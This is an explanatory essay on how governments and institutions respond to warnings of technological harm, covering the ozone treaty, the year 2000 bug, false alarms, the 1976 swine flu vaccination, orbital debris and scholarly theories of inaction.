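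China and India stayed out of the treaty until 1990, when members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. Both joined soon afterwards. The fund's payments are small for what they achieve. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which runs the treaty's meetings, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million of new money. The new money comes to $120 million a year, about a ninth of what the American government paid in fiscal 2025 for failing to collect spent nuclear fuel.

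### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals last so long. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of NOAA Chemical Sciences Laboratory's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) has since appeared, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

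A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. NOAA reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because the polar vortex was unusually strong. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

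The treaty also contains mistakes, including an exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the delay in the ozone layer's recovery to this exemption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these emissions, together with space debris, could set recovery back by up to a decade.

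Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Parties to the treaty added them in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, which 164 parties have ratified. WMO expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of these gases peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Enforcement has mostly worked, with some help from outside scientists. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But at the November 2026 meeting, members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on further measures against illegal trade.

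Even in this successful case, the treaty came thirteen years after the first warning. The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of warnings that governments had heeded too slowly includes a chapter on ozone, written by Farman.

### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 bug began in the 1950s and 1960s, when memory was extremely expensive and programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, such as "65" for 1965. They expected owners to replace the machines and programs long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. For someone born in 1965, a program that calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year correctly gets 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but gets 0 − 65 = −65 in 2000. It may then refuse a pension, miscalculate interest or stop.

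Robert Bemer, an American programmer who had helped design the standard code for text in computers, published warnings about two-digit years in 1971 and 1979. The harm, its mechanism and its date were clear, and so was the remedy of writing years with four digits, but hardly anyone acted. In 1968 the federal government had adopted a standard with two-digit years for exchanging data between agencies, and new programs had to work with old files. A manager who made the repair in 1979 would also have paid for it twenty years before anyone saw the benefit.

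Yet fixing the bug had advantages that dealing with nuclear waste and privacy lacked. A bank that fixed its own computers kept most of the benefit, nobody could move the deadline, and no legislature had to agree first. Most organisations still put off the work until the second half of the 1990s. In early 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained that many company boards saw the bug as a technical matter that did not need their attention, and that national emergency planning was only just beginning. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, had said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

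*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that Americans spent $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion in federal spending. The date change then passed quietly. Hundreds of faults were reported, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and the partial loss of data from a spy satellite system, but most were fixed quickly.

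### Why a successful response destroys the evidence

A quiet New Year is what anyone would expect if the repairs had worked, and also what anyone would expect if the danger had never existed. Suppose an observer thinks beforehand that there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is real, the night will be quiet with a probability of 0.9 if everyone has made repairs and 0.1 if nobody has. If it is not real, the night will be quiet anyway. Bayes' rule gives the observer's belief after a quiet night:

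| | Calculation | Belief that the danger was real |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone repaired | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) | 47% |
| Nobody repaired | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) | 9% |

An uneventful night after thorough repairs should therefore change few people's minds about whether the money was well spent. The useful evidence comes from places that made few repairs.

That evidence favours the sceptics. Many countries had started late and spent much less than the United States, and the Senate committee admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". Critics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin have argued that most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke. The committee replied that Americans had known little about how much other countries relied on computers, and that many of those countries had made quick repairs in the last two months using what others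 had learned. It added that some had simply set their clocks back. Bennett also told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report faults, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Embarrassment may have kept minor faults from being reported, but it could not have hidden a long power cut.

Engineers also tested the warning directly by setting computers' clocks forward. The tests showed that it was partly right, because many business programs did fail. But forecasters had also expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail, and testing in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%. Failures could cause serious harm. In early 2000, an overlooked program in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

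The repairs to large financial and government systems were probably worth the money, but much of the work on chips and small businesses probably was not. Nobody can reliably estimate either share. The committee judged that all the spending had been necessary, but it had urged people to spend for two years, and its own figures on chips suggest that some of it was not.

Ozone doesn't raise the same doubt, partly because governments acted too late to prevent all the damage. Scientists can measure the hole and watch the chemicals that caused it decline. If governments had banned CFCs in 1974 and no hole had ever appeared, many people would now call the ban an overreaction. Some did even after the hole appeared. The 1994 book *Eco-Sanity*, for example, presented ozone loss as an exaggerated scare.

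### How common are false alarms?

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency had asked industry representatives for examples when it prepared its 2001 volume, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation, including *Eco-Sanity*.

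They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies first, then national agencies, then the scientific literature. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
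| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the 1976 swine flu vaccination, the long American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real risks that governments ignored.

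Their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. Four out of 88 is about 5%, but the 32 unsettled cases should not count for either side. In the settled cases where a regulator acted, there were 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, so one alarm in eight was false. The 11 alarms that did not lead to regulation matter too, because a false alarm can do harm without it. The false vaccine scare persuaded parents not to vaccinate their children, even though no government banned the vaccine. If all 11 were false, which is unlikely, the share of false alarms would rise to 15 out of 43, or about a third.

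The standard of proof is also lopsided, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Some unsettled cases may become false alarms as evidence accumulates. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Many critics also complain that regulators overreact to small but real risks, but such overreactions can never be false alarms under this definition.

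Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try. Their work shows that critics of regulation had labelled many real dangers as scares, but it doesn't show how often warnings in general are false, because nobody has followed up a random sample of them.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

The 1976 flu vaccination campaign shows the harm a false alarm can do. That January, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and every new strain scientists had identified until then had gone on to cause a major epidemic. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, about 200 million people.

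The pandemic never came. By the middle of December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and suspended the programme. About 40 million people had received the vaccine. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed the syndrome, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. Those rates imply 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated, of which fewer than 40 would have happened anyway. Hansen and Tickner report that the federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme, the states spent about $24 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits cost roughly another $100 million.

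The vaccination programme's bad outcome does not by itself make it a bad decision. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar economic loss, the $135 million programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. With the eventual bill of about $225 million, the threshold rises to about 12%, and counting the lives at stake would lower it a great deal. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the affair for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance at anywhere from 2 to 20%, but Ford heard unanimous support for the programme instead of these estimates.

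A member of the advisory committee suggested a cheaper option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Others dismissed the idea during a break in the meeting, because delivering the doses would take too long once an outbreak had begun. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks. New evidence then suggested that the virus was less dangerous than officials had feared. When British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. The programme's scientists knew of the British results. According to David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, officials reconsidered the programme three times, but they did not stop it until the reports of nerve disease came in.

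Sencer pressed for immediate vaccination and lost his job in 1977. Officials who ignore a warning about nuclear waste or privacy rarely face a similar penalty, because they have usually left office before anyone can tell whether the warning was right.

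## Orbital debris: a collision warning partly heeded, 1978 to 2026

The warning about orbital debris got a stronger response than the warnings about nuclear waste and privacy, but a weaker one than the warning about CFCs. Two NASA scientists predicted in 1978 that dead satellites and rockets would begin to collide and break apart. Space agencies have since prevented many explosions in orbit and set limits on how long a spacecraft should stay there after its mission. They have not brought down the debris that was already in orbit, and no international rule limits how many satellites a company can launch.

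### Why collisions grow faster than explosions

In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA's Johnson Space Center calculated that a belt of man-made fragments could begin to form around the Earth before 2000 and become more dangerous to spacecraft than natural meteoroids. Both had studied meteoroids, and they borrowed a theory about the asteroid belt, in which asteroids collide and the fragments go on to hit other asteroids. The same process in Earth orbit is called collisional cascading, popularly known as the Kessler syndrome.

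The calculation treats objects in orbit like molecules in a gas. It needs their spatial density (how many there are per cubic kilometre), their relative speed and their collision area, which is the size of the target that one presents to another. Orbits cross at many angles, so two objects typically approach each other at about 10 kilometres a second. At that speed, an object with a collision area of 4 square metres sweeps through 40,000 cubic metres every second, and it hits anything else in that space. For *N* objects spread evenly through a volume *V*, with collision area *A* and relative speed *v*,

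collisions per second = ½ × *N*² × *A* × *v* / *V*

The ½ avoids counting each pair twice.

*The Kessler Syndrome*, a 2010 paper by Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, reports that the 1978 model used 3,866 catalogued objects and an average collision area of 4 square metres. Spreading those objects evenly between 200 and 2,000 kilometres above the Earth gives about 0.007 collisions a year. Kessler and Cour-Palais got 0.013, or one every 77 years, largely because real objects are concentrated at certain altitudes.

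The number of objects is squared because any object can hit any other. Ten objects make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. An old rocket's chance of exploding does not depend on what else is in orbit, so doubling the number of rockets doubles the explosions but roughly quadruples the collisions between them. If the number of objects keeps growing, collisions must eventually become the larger source of debris, however rare they are at first.

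Kessler (2009), in the essay *The Kessler Syndrome*, applied this rule to that year's catalogue of about 13,000 objects, 3.4 times as many as in 1978. The collision rate should therefore be about 11 times as high. Kessler rounded this to ten times, or 0.13 catastrophic collisions a year, one every eight years.

| Catalogued objects | Catastrophic collisions a year, by the square rule |
|---|---|
| 3,866 (1976 catalogue) | 0.013 |
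| 13,000 (2009) | 0.15 |
| 40,000 (2025) | 1.4 |

The last row is clearly wrong, because satellites are not shattering one another every year. The rule assumes nothing steers, but about 11,000 of the 40,000 objects are active satellites, many of which can move out of the way. It also assumes new objects follow the same orbits as old ones, whereas most new satellites fly lower. Better sensors have also added smaller objects to the catalogue, many of them too light to destroy a satellite. The rule can still estimate what the collision rate would be if everyone stopped steering, but the actual rate now depends heavily on how well operators keep their satellites apart.

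### The forecast and the record

Kessler and Cour-Palais assumed several rates of growth for the catalogue, including 320 and 510 objects a year. The actual average over fifty years was about 300. It stayed below both rates because engineers prevented some explosions, launches fell after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a more active Sun expanded the atmosphere, which dragged more debris down. At 300 objects a year, the 1978 model predicts the first catastrophic collision around 2000, and at 320 it predicts two by 2009.

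Kessler and colleagues list four accidental high-speed collisions between catalogued objects up to 2009.

| Date | Objects | Altitude | Catalogued fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | Cosmos 1934 and debris from Cosmos 926 | 980 km | 2 |
| July 1996 | French satellite Cerise and a fragment of an Ariane rocket | 685 km | 1 |
| January 2005 | American rocket stage and a fragment from a Chinese explosion | 885 km | 4 |
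| February 2009 | Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 | 790 km | More than 1,500 by early 2010 |

Only the last collision was catastrophic. Iridium 33, a working communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one, collided at 11.6 kilometres a second. Observers eventually catalogued more than 2,300 fragments, about 700 of which were still in orbit in 2026, according to *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026).

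The model had therefore predicted half as many collisions as occurred and twice as many catastrophic ones, although the numbers are too small to prove much. Kessler and Cour-Palais had underestimated the size of the targets but assumed that every hit would destroy a satellite, and these two errors partly cancelled out. The fragment that hit Cerise in 1996 only cut off its stabilising boom.

Kessler and Cour-Palais were also about right on the amount of small debris, but partly for the wrong reason. Much of it came from explosions, flecks of paint, rocket exhaust and coolant that leaked from nuclear reactors, rather than from the collisions they expected. Still, they got the main harm and its approximate date right, and they suggested leaving fewer dead rockets and satellites in orbit to limit it. Few forecasts of technological harm have done as well. Early forecasts of ozone loss, for example,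 did not include the ozone hole.

Nobody has recorded another collision on the scale of the one in 2009. A steady rate of 0.13 a year would have produced about two more catastrophic collisions by the end of 2026, and the chance of seeing none at that rate is about 10%. Kessler's figure may be somewhat too high, collision avoidance may be working, or operators may have been lucky.

### Decades, not hours

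In the 2013 film *Gravity*, a cascade of collisions destroys all communications satellites in about 90 minutes. The journalist Jon Kelvey interviewed seven experts, who all agreed that a real cascade would take decades or centuries. Kessler wrote that he had never meant the term "Kessler syndrome" to describe something that happens in days or months.

A cascade of collisions can be slow and very hard to stop. In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (2025), Lewis and Kessler estimate that a typical catastrophic collision produces 112 fragments heavy enough to break up another satellite of the same size. If each fragment has a 2% chance of doing so before it falls back to Earth, one collision will lead to about two more, those two to about four, and so on. But if the fragments take a century to fall, each step may take decades.

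How long fragments stay in orbit depends on their altitude. Below about 600 kilometres, air drag usually clears them within years. At 800 or 900 kilometres this takes centuries, and at 1,000 kilometres it takes millennia.

Researchers use two thresholds for the number of intact satellites and rockets at a given altitude. Above the "unstable" threshold, fragments multiply until their number levels off at a higher level. Above the "runaway" threshold, they keep multiplying as long as operators replace lost satellites. Lewis and Kessler found that the March 2025 population exceeded the unstable threshold everywhere between 400 and 1,000 kilometres, and the runaway threshold almost everywhere above 520. However, they assumed that satellites cannot steer, which Lewis has since said probably made the results too pessimistic.

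In a severe cascade, satellites in some orbits would probably fail too often to be worth launching. People could still leave Earth, because a spacecraft bound for the Moon crosses the crowded altitudes quickly.

### From a tenth of one job to international guidelines

In *A Partial History of Orbital Debris*, Kessler describes how little support his work on debris had at first. NASA abolished his division just after he and Cour-Palais submitted their paper. In December 1977 the director of the Johnson Space Center agreed that Kessler could spend 10 to 20% of his time on debris, and his new boss held him to 10%. He later told Aerospace America that he had published the paper without his managers' permission.

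The paper attracted attention in Congress, the press and the United Nations. In March 1979 Kessler briefed the center's director, Christopher Kraft, who said they "would be crazy not to continue". NASA headquarters provided $70,000 starting in October.

The first real success was in preventing explosions. Kessler had found that six launches of NASA's Delta rocket accounted for 20% of all catalogued objects, because the upper stages had exploded in orbit with fuel left in their tanks. After another one exploded in January 1981, NASA had its Delta stages use up their leftover fuel once they had delivered their satellites. When Kessler wrote his history in 1993, no Delta second stage launched after 1981 had exploded. The fix was cheap, and NASA could order it on its own.

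Many officials doubted the rest of the argument until they saw physical damage. In June 1983 a particle about 0.2 millimetres across made a crater 4 millimetres wide in a Space Shuttle window. Kessler's team found titanium in the crater, which meant that the particle was man-made. In 1984 Edward Aldridge, the under secretary of the Air Force, was struggling to follow a briefing when Kessler handed him the damaged piece of window. Aldridge replied that "one person's data point is worth a thousand people's speculation".

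The warning had less effect on military plans. In 1985 the Air Force destroyed a satellite in a weapons test, although NASA had predicted that the fragments would threaten its planned space station and had suggested alternatives. The next year, a general who had run the NASA office that funded Kessler's work was in charge of a similar test, and he ordered that all the debris fall back to Earth quickly.

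In a directive signed on 11 February 1988, President Reagan told all American space programmes to try to minimise debris. The main space agencies formed the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee in 1993 and published guidelines in 2002. Under these guidelines, operators should avoid releasing debris, prevent explosions, avoid collisions and clear busy orbits after a mission. The 25-year rule is that a satellite or rocket stage in low Earth orbit (below 2,000 kilometres) should come down within 25 years of finishing its work.

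The guidelines are not binding unless a government writes them into its own rules. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, cut the limit to five years. The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted the same limit for its own missions in 2023. The presidential directive came ten years after the 1978 paper, the international guidelines came after 24 years, and the five-year rule came after 44.

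### How many operators comply

ESA (2025) counted about 40,000 tracked objects and estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces were larger than a centimetre, big enough to cause catastrophic damage. About 90% of rocket stages in low orbits were meeting the 25-year limit, and about 80% would also have met the five-year limit.

Overall compliance rates can overstate how much operators do, because a satellite that flies low enough will come down in time even if its owner does nothing. ESA (2026) reports that 86 to 99% of satellites under a tonne that have finished their missions since 2020, depending on size, were in orbits this low. Only 57% of heavier satellites, which would produce the most debris, were on course to come down within 25 years.

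A better test leaves out everything that would have come down in time anyway. The ranges below show how much success rates have varied over roughly the past decade. Most have trended upward.

| Objects that had to manoeuvre to comply | Met the 25-year limit | Met the 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 5 to 85% | 5 to 65% |
| Rocket stages | 45 to 90% | 30 to 80% |

Rocket operators now steer more than 65% of their stages to a controlled re-entry, up from about 10% ten years ago.

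This progress is still too slow. The usual target is for 90% of missions to clear their orbits, but operators launched more than 4,000 satellites in 2025, and a 10% failure rate would leave 400 dead satellites from that year. ESA wants the success rate to approach 100%. If launches and disposal continue as they are, it expects the long-term risk to reach four times the level it considers sustainable.

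Explosions also continue, although engineers have known how to prevent many of them since 1981. About ten objects a year have broken up over the past two decades, not counting those destroyed deliberately, and some broke up because operators still fly designs with known faults. Break-ups in 2024, mostly related to propulsion, added more than 3,000 catalogued fragments. Collisions have not yet become the main source of debris, though Kessler expected them to.

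### Large constellations

The guidelines date from when companies launched satellites a few at a time. SpaceX's Starlink internet service alone had more than 11,000 in orbit by October 2026. In the first seven months of that year, the FCC received applications for over 1.2 million more, many of them for data centres in space.

In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) used essentially the formula above to estimate how soon a collision could happen if every satellite suddenly stopped steering. They defined a possible collision as two satellites passing less than 10 metres apart, or a satellite and a piece of debris passing less than 5 metres apart.

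| Date | Expected time to a possible collision | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | Under 1% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

Many such passes would be misses, and a stricter definition gives 23 days for June 2025. The measure also does not indicate whether a cascade has begun, but it shows how much safety now depends on continuous steering. Starlink's satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. A severe solar storm could disrupt this steering by making satellites' positions uncertain by several kilometres.

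Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, examines whether a constellation could produce a growing cloud of debris even if nothing else were in orbit. He assumed that steering works perfectly and removes 99% of the collision risk, and that only 1% of satellites fail. After adjusting some of the satellites' characteristics, he still found that nine of 16 planned or existing constellations exceeded their critical size, six of them at the runaway level. Some of these results are sensitive to the assumptions. For example, one constellation of tiny satellites exceeds its critical size only if the satellites cannot steer.

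A planned constellation of 528 satellites exceeded the unstable threshold, but a Starlink system of 15,000 did not, because the result depends on altitude and design as well as the number of satellites.

Regulators mostly judge satellites one at a time, which hides the combined risk. ESA's own standard, for example, requires a dead spacecraft to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of hitting anything larger than a centimetre. That limit is strict for a single mission, but a company that replaces 10,000 satellites every five years, each only just meeting the limit, should expect about ten such collisions every five years. American regulators also treat the risk of hitting a large object as zero for as long as a satellite can steer.

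The five-year rule can also conflict with collision avoidance. Operators often lower an old satellite, drain its fuel and batteries so that it cannot explode, and let it fall. But a drained satellite cannot steer and may drift through busy altitudes for years. Lewis found that constellations could be larger if operators kept control of their satellites until re-entry, as some companies already do.

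### Why operators do not pay for the risk they add

Each satellite makes its orbit slightly more dangerous for all the others, but its owner bears only part of the added risk. Debris is therefore a collective action problem, and the square rule can be used to estimate how much of that risk other owners may bear.

In an invented example, ten companies have 1,000 satellites each, and collisions cost them $100 million a year in total, or $10,000 per satellite. One company considers launching another, which would earn a profit of $15,000 a year before collision losses. By the square rule, total losses would rise by about $20,000 a year. The company would bear $11,000 of this: $10,000 for the new satellite and $1 for each of its 1,000 existing ones. The other companies would bear the remaining $9,000. The launch would make the company $4,000 a year better off and the industry as a whole $5,000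 worse off.

An orbital use fee would charge the company for the $9,000 cost it imposes on others. Its launch would no longer be profitable, but a satellite worth $25,000 a year would still be worth launching. The fee could be lower for satellites that create less risk, which would reward companies for flying lower or steering better. The economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated in 2020 that a fee rising to about $235,000 per satellite per year by 2040 would more than quadruple the long-run value of the satellite industry, because operators would lose fewer satellites. But governments would have to agree on the fee, or companies could register their satellites in whichever country charged the least.

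The same arithmetic suggests that a dominant company has more reason to be careful. If one firm owned 9,000 of the 10,000 satellites, it would bear about $19,000 of the extra $20,000, so it would not launch the satellite even without a fee. This may help explain why SpaceX is lowering many of its satellites to altitudes with less debris and gives other operators free data on close approaches. But no company bears the losses of people who will use the same orbits in a hundred years.

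### Removing what is already there

A fee on new satellites would not remove those already in orbit. ESA expects debris in low orbit to keep growing even if all launches stopped, because existing objects will keep colliding. Kessler and colleagues reported in 2010 that removing five large objects a year would keep the number of catalogued fragments from rising, provided that 90% of new missions also cleared their orbits. They ranked candidates for removal by multiplying an object's mass by its chance of a collision, so an eight-tonne rocket stage with a 1% chance would come before a one-tonne satellite with a 5% chance. The number of removals needed is probably higher now, because they did not account for constellations of thousands of satellites.

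As of November 2026 nobody had removed a single piece of debris from orbit, according to Gopalan and Honnappa. A Japanese company, Astroscale, inspected an old rocket stage at close range in 2024 and plans to bring it down with a mission that should launch in the year from April 2027. ESA plans to remove one dead object with a mission called ClearSpace-1 in 2028. (Debris hit its original target, a discarded rocket part, while the mission was still in preparation.)

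These missions cost about $100 million each, so removing five objects a year would cost about $500 million at present prices. That is under 5% of Starlink's revenue in 2025, but no single operator or government would gain enough to want to pay it alone. International law is another obstacle, because a dead satellite still belongs to the country that launched it and others need permission to touch it.

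### How urgent is it?

The experts Kelvey interviewed agreed that the basic theory was sound and that operators should clean up, but disagreed about whether a cascade had started. Abhishek Tripathi, who runs spacecraft operations at a Berkeley laboratory, doubted that peaceful activity would ever cause one and worried more about war in space. Mark Matney of NASA called the 2009 collision "the opening move". He put the chance of another major collision at about one in ten each year, but did not think the problem was acute and expected costs to rise gradually.

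NASA's model shows debris across low orbit as a whole growing linearly over the next 200 years, whereas researchers at MIT find that growth could become exponential if there is too much traffic. Lewis told Scientific American that low orbit already holds more objects than is safe. Kessler considers climate change a much more important problem than orbital debris.

Waiting for a clear answer could be harmful, because the amount of debris may be a late sign of trouble. Gopalan and Honnappa modelled an orbit where operators find it harder to avoid collisions as fragments multiply and tracking systems become overloaded. In their model, the number of fragments can stay low for a while after the launch rate passes a safe level, and then jump. Returning to the old launch rate does not undo the jump.

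In this model, better collision avoidance raises the safe launch rate but makes recovery harder. If 10% of avoidance attempts fail even when there are few fragments, operators have to cut launches to 15% below the tipping point to escape the high-debris state, compared with 39% below it if only 0.5% fail. The model is deliberately simple and does not estimate the safe launch rate for any real orbit, so nobody can use it to tell how close today's constellations are to the tipping point.

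## How scholars have explained the failure to act on warnings

When people do not act on a warning, the fault may lie with the message, the receiver or the institution. The message may be ambiguous, or one of so many that nobody can tell which to believe. The receiver may be biased or have a motive to doubt the warning. An institution's terms of office, veto points and lobbyists may discourage action even when everyone in it believes the warning. One way to tell these apart is to ask what would have changed the result. The message was at fault if a clearer warning would have led to action, and the receiver was at fault if a different official in the same job would have acted. If any official in that job would also have failed to act, the institution was at fault.

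### Olson on groups, 1965

The economist Mancur Olson set out the modern theory of the collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In *collective action*, a dictionary article on the theory, Olson (2008) writes that a group can organise despite this problem if it is small or has "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes.

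Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and would bring an industry $10 million. If the industry has two equal firms, either would pay for the whole campaign, because it would keep $5 million of the benefit. If it has 100 equal firms, each would keep only $100,000, so none would pay for it alone.

Olson's evidence is mostly about membership of organisations. Most consumers in every major country do not belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers, and the unemployed are not organised anywhere. Large groups that do organise usually offer members extra benefits. For example, American farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates that farmers get from cooperatives, and doctors' associations offer journals, insurance and referrals.

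Olson's theory blames the institution, because even a clear warning leaves the people at risk numerous and scattered.

The best objection to the theory is that it predicts less action than occurs. Melnick made this point about American pollution laws. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) make it about climate change in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*. They reviewed data, archives and interviews and found little evidence that countries hold back because they expect others to free-ride. They think conflict over who gains and who loses explains climate politics better.

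Their criticism is strongest against the idea that every country is waiting for the others. It is weaker against Olson's point about small, well-organised industries, which often win this sort of conflict. A country that acts alone doesn't disprove Olson's theory, because he expected the group member with the most to gain to do some of the work for everyone.

### Downs on public attention, 1972

The economist Anthony Downs blamed the public. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) divides the life of an issue into five stages. At first only experts know about the problem. Then a crisis alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can solve it. Next they learn what a solution would cost. Their interest then gradually declines, and in the last stage the issue gets only occasional attention.

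Downs based the cycle on an impression of one issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on many policy areas, using changes in the organisation of the federal government to measure activity. Activity rose and fell in cycles, and it peaked during or just after the peak in public concern.

This result also suggests the main objection to Downs. Later critics complained that he had overlooked how new institutions can keep attention alive. A new agency can keep working after the public has lost interest, so brief attention may be enough if a government creates a lasting institution before that attention fades.

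### Betts on intelligence failures, 1978

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, studied surprise attacks and other failures of military intelligence. He blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismissed correct estimates, and less on analysts who missed the evidence. The warnings themselves also contribute to these failures, because evidence about an enemy's plans is nearly always ambiguous.

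Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming and boasted, "I was only wrong twice." He was right in 46 of 48 years, or 96% of the time. A colleague who predicted both wars but also gave false warnings in five other years would have been far more useful to the government, even though only 90% of the colleague's yearly forecasts and two of the seven warnings would have been correct.

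False warnings make people less willing to believe later ones. In May 1973 Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely than they would that October. None came, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility. Before Egypt and Syria attacked in October, he could not persuade colleagues who trusted the more reassuring intelligence.

Betts therefore doubted most of the usual remedies. Assuming the worst every time, for example, would produce more false alarms like the one in May. He concluded that some intelligence failures are inevitable.

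Relying on famous failures weakens this argument. According to a CIA-published review of Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, we tend not to notice disasters that did not happen, so a list of failures cannot show how often leaders dismiss good warnings. Betts's theory may also apply less well to technology problems such as a leaking waste tank or a dead satellite, because they don't involve an enemy trying to hide a planned attack.

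### Collingridge on knowledge and control, 1980

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. Governments can control a new technology fairly easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do, because that depends on how people come to use it. By the time they know, many people and companies depend on the technology and resist control. The failure to act therefore stems from vague warnings at first and from institutions later. Collingridge's main evidence came from nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

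In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson argues that the dilemma is real but varies in severity, because some risks are easier to understand or control than others. Parson points out that industrial democracies have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution and limited the risks of many new technologies, which would have been impossible if the dilemma were literally true.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control |
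|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: harm works in a familiar way | Known pollutants from a new process | Good | Slow, but catches up |
| Easier: precaution built into a complex system | Reactor safety, airliners | Limited | Strong |
| Easier: research itself is the danger | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Very limited | Very strong |
| Harder: harm works in a newly discovered way | Smog, acid rain, CFCs | Disputed at first | Industry already depends on the product |
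| Harder: harm depends on how people behave | Smartphones and driving | Poor until use spreads | Means policing many users |
| Harder: technology is loosely defined | Nanotechnology, artificial intelligence | Poor, because uses vary so much | Rules easily miss their target |

Chemists already know what sulphur in smoke does, even when the factory process that produces it is new. Supporters of regulation often fail in their first attempt or two even when the harm is this well understood. It becomes easier to show that the harm is large as the industry grows, and easier to show that controls are affordable as engineers improve the equipment.

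Reactors and airliners are safe, even though nobody can calculate every way they might fail, because competent organisations run them, engineers can add several layers of backup, and no lobby openly opposes preventing meltdowns or crashes. Parson estimates that the Chernobyl accident will eventually have killed about 4,000 people, whereas pollution from US coal plants killed about 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone.

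Parson admits that a few decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence about very rare catastrophes, and does not count nuclear waste as part of the success. For research, the main advantage is that public funders can attach conditions to the work or pause it. Nothing terrible followed from the early genetic experiments or the colliders, but Parson concedes that this may have been luck.

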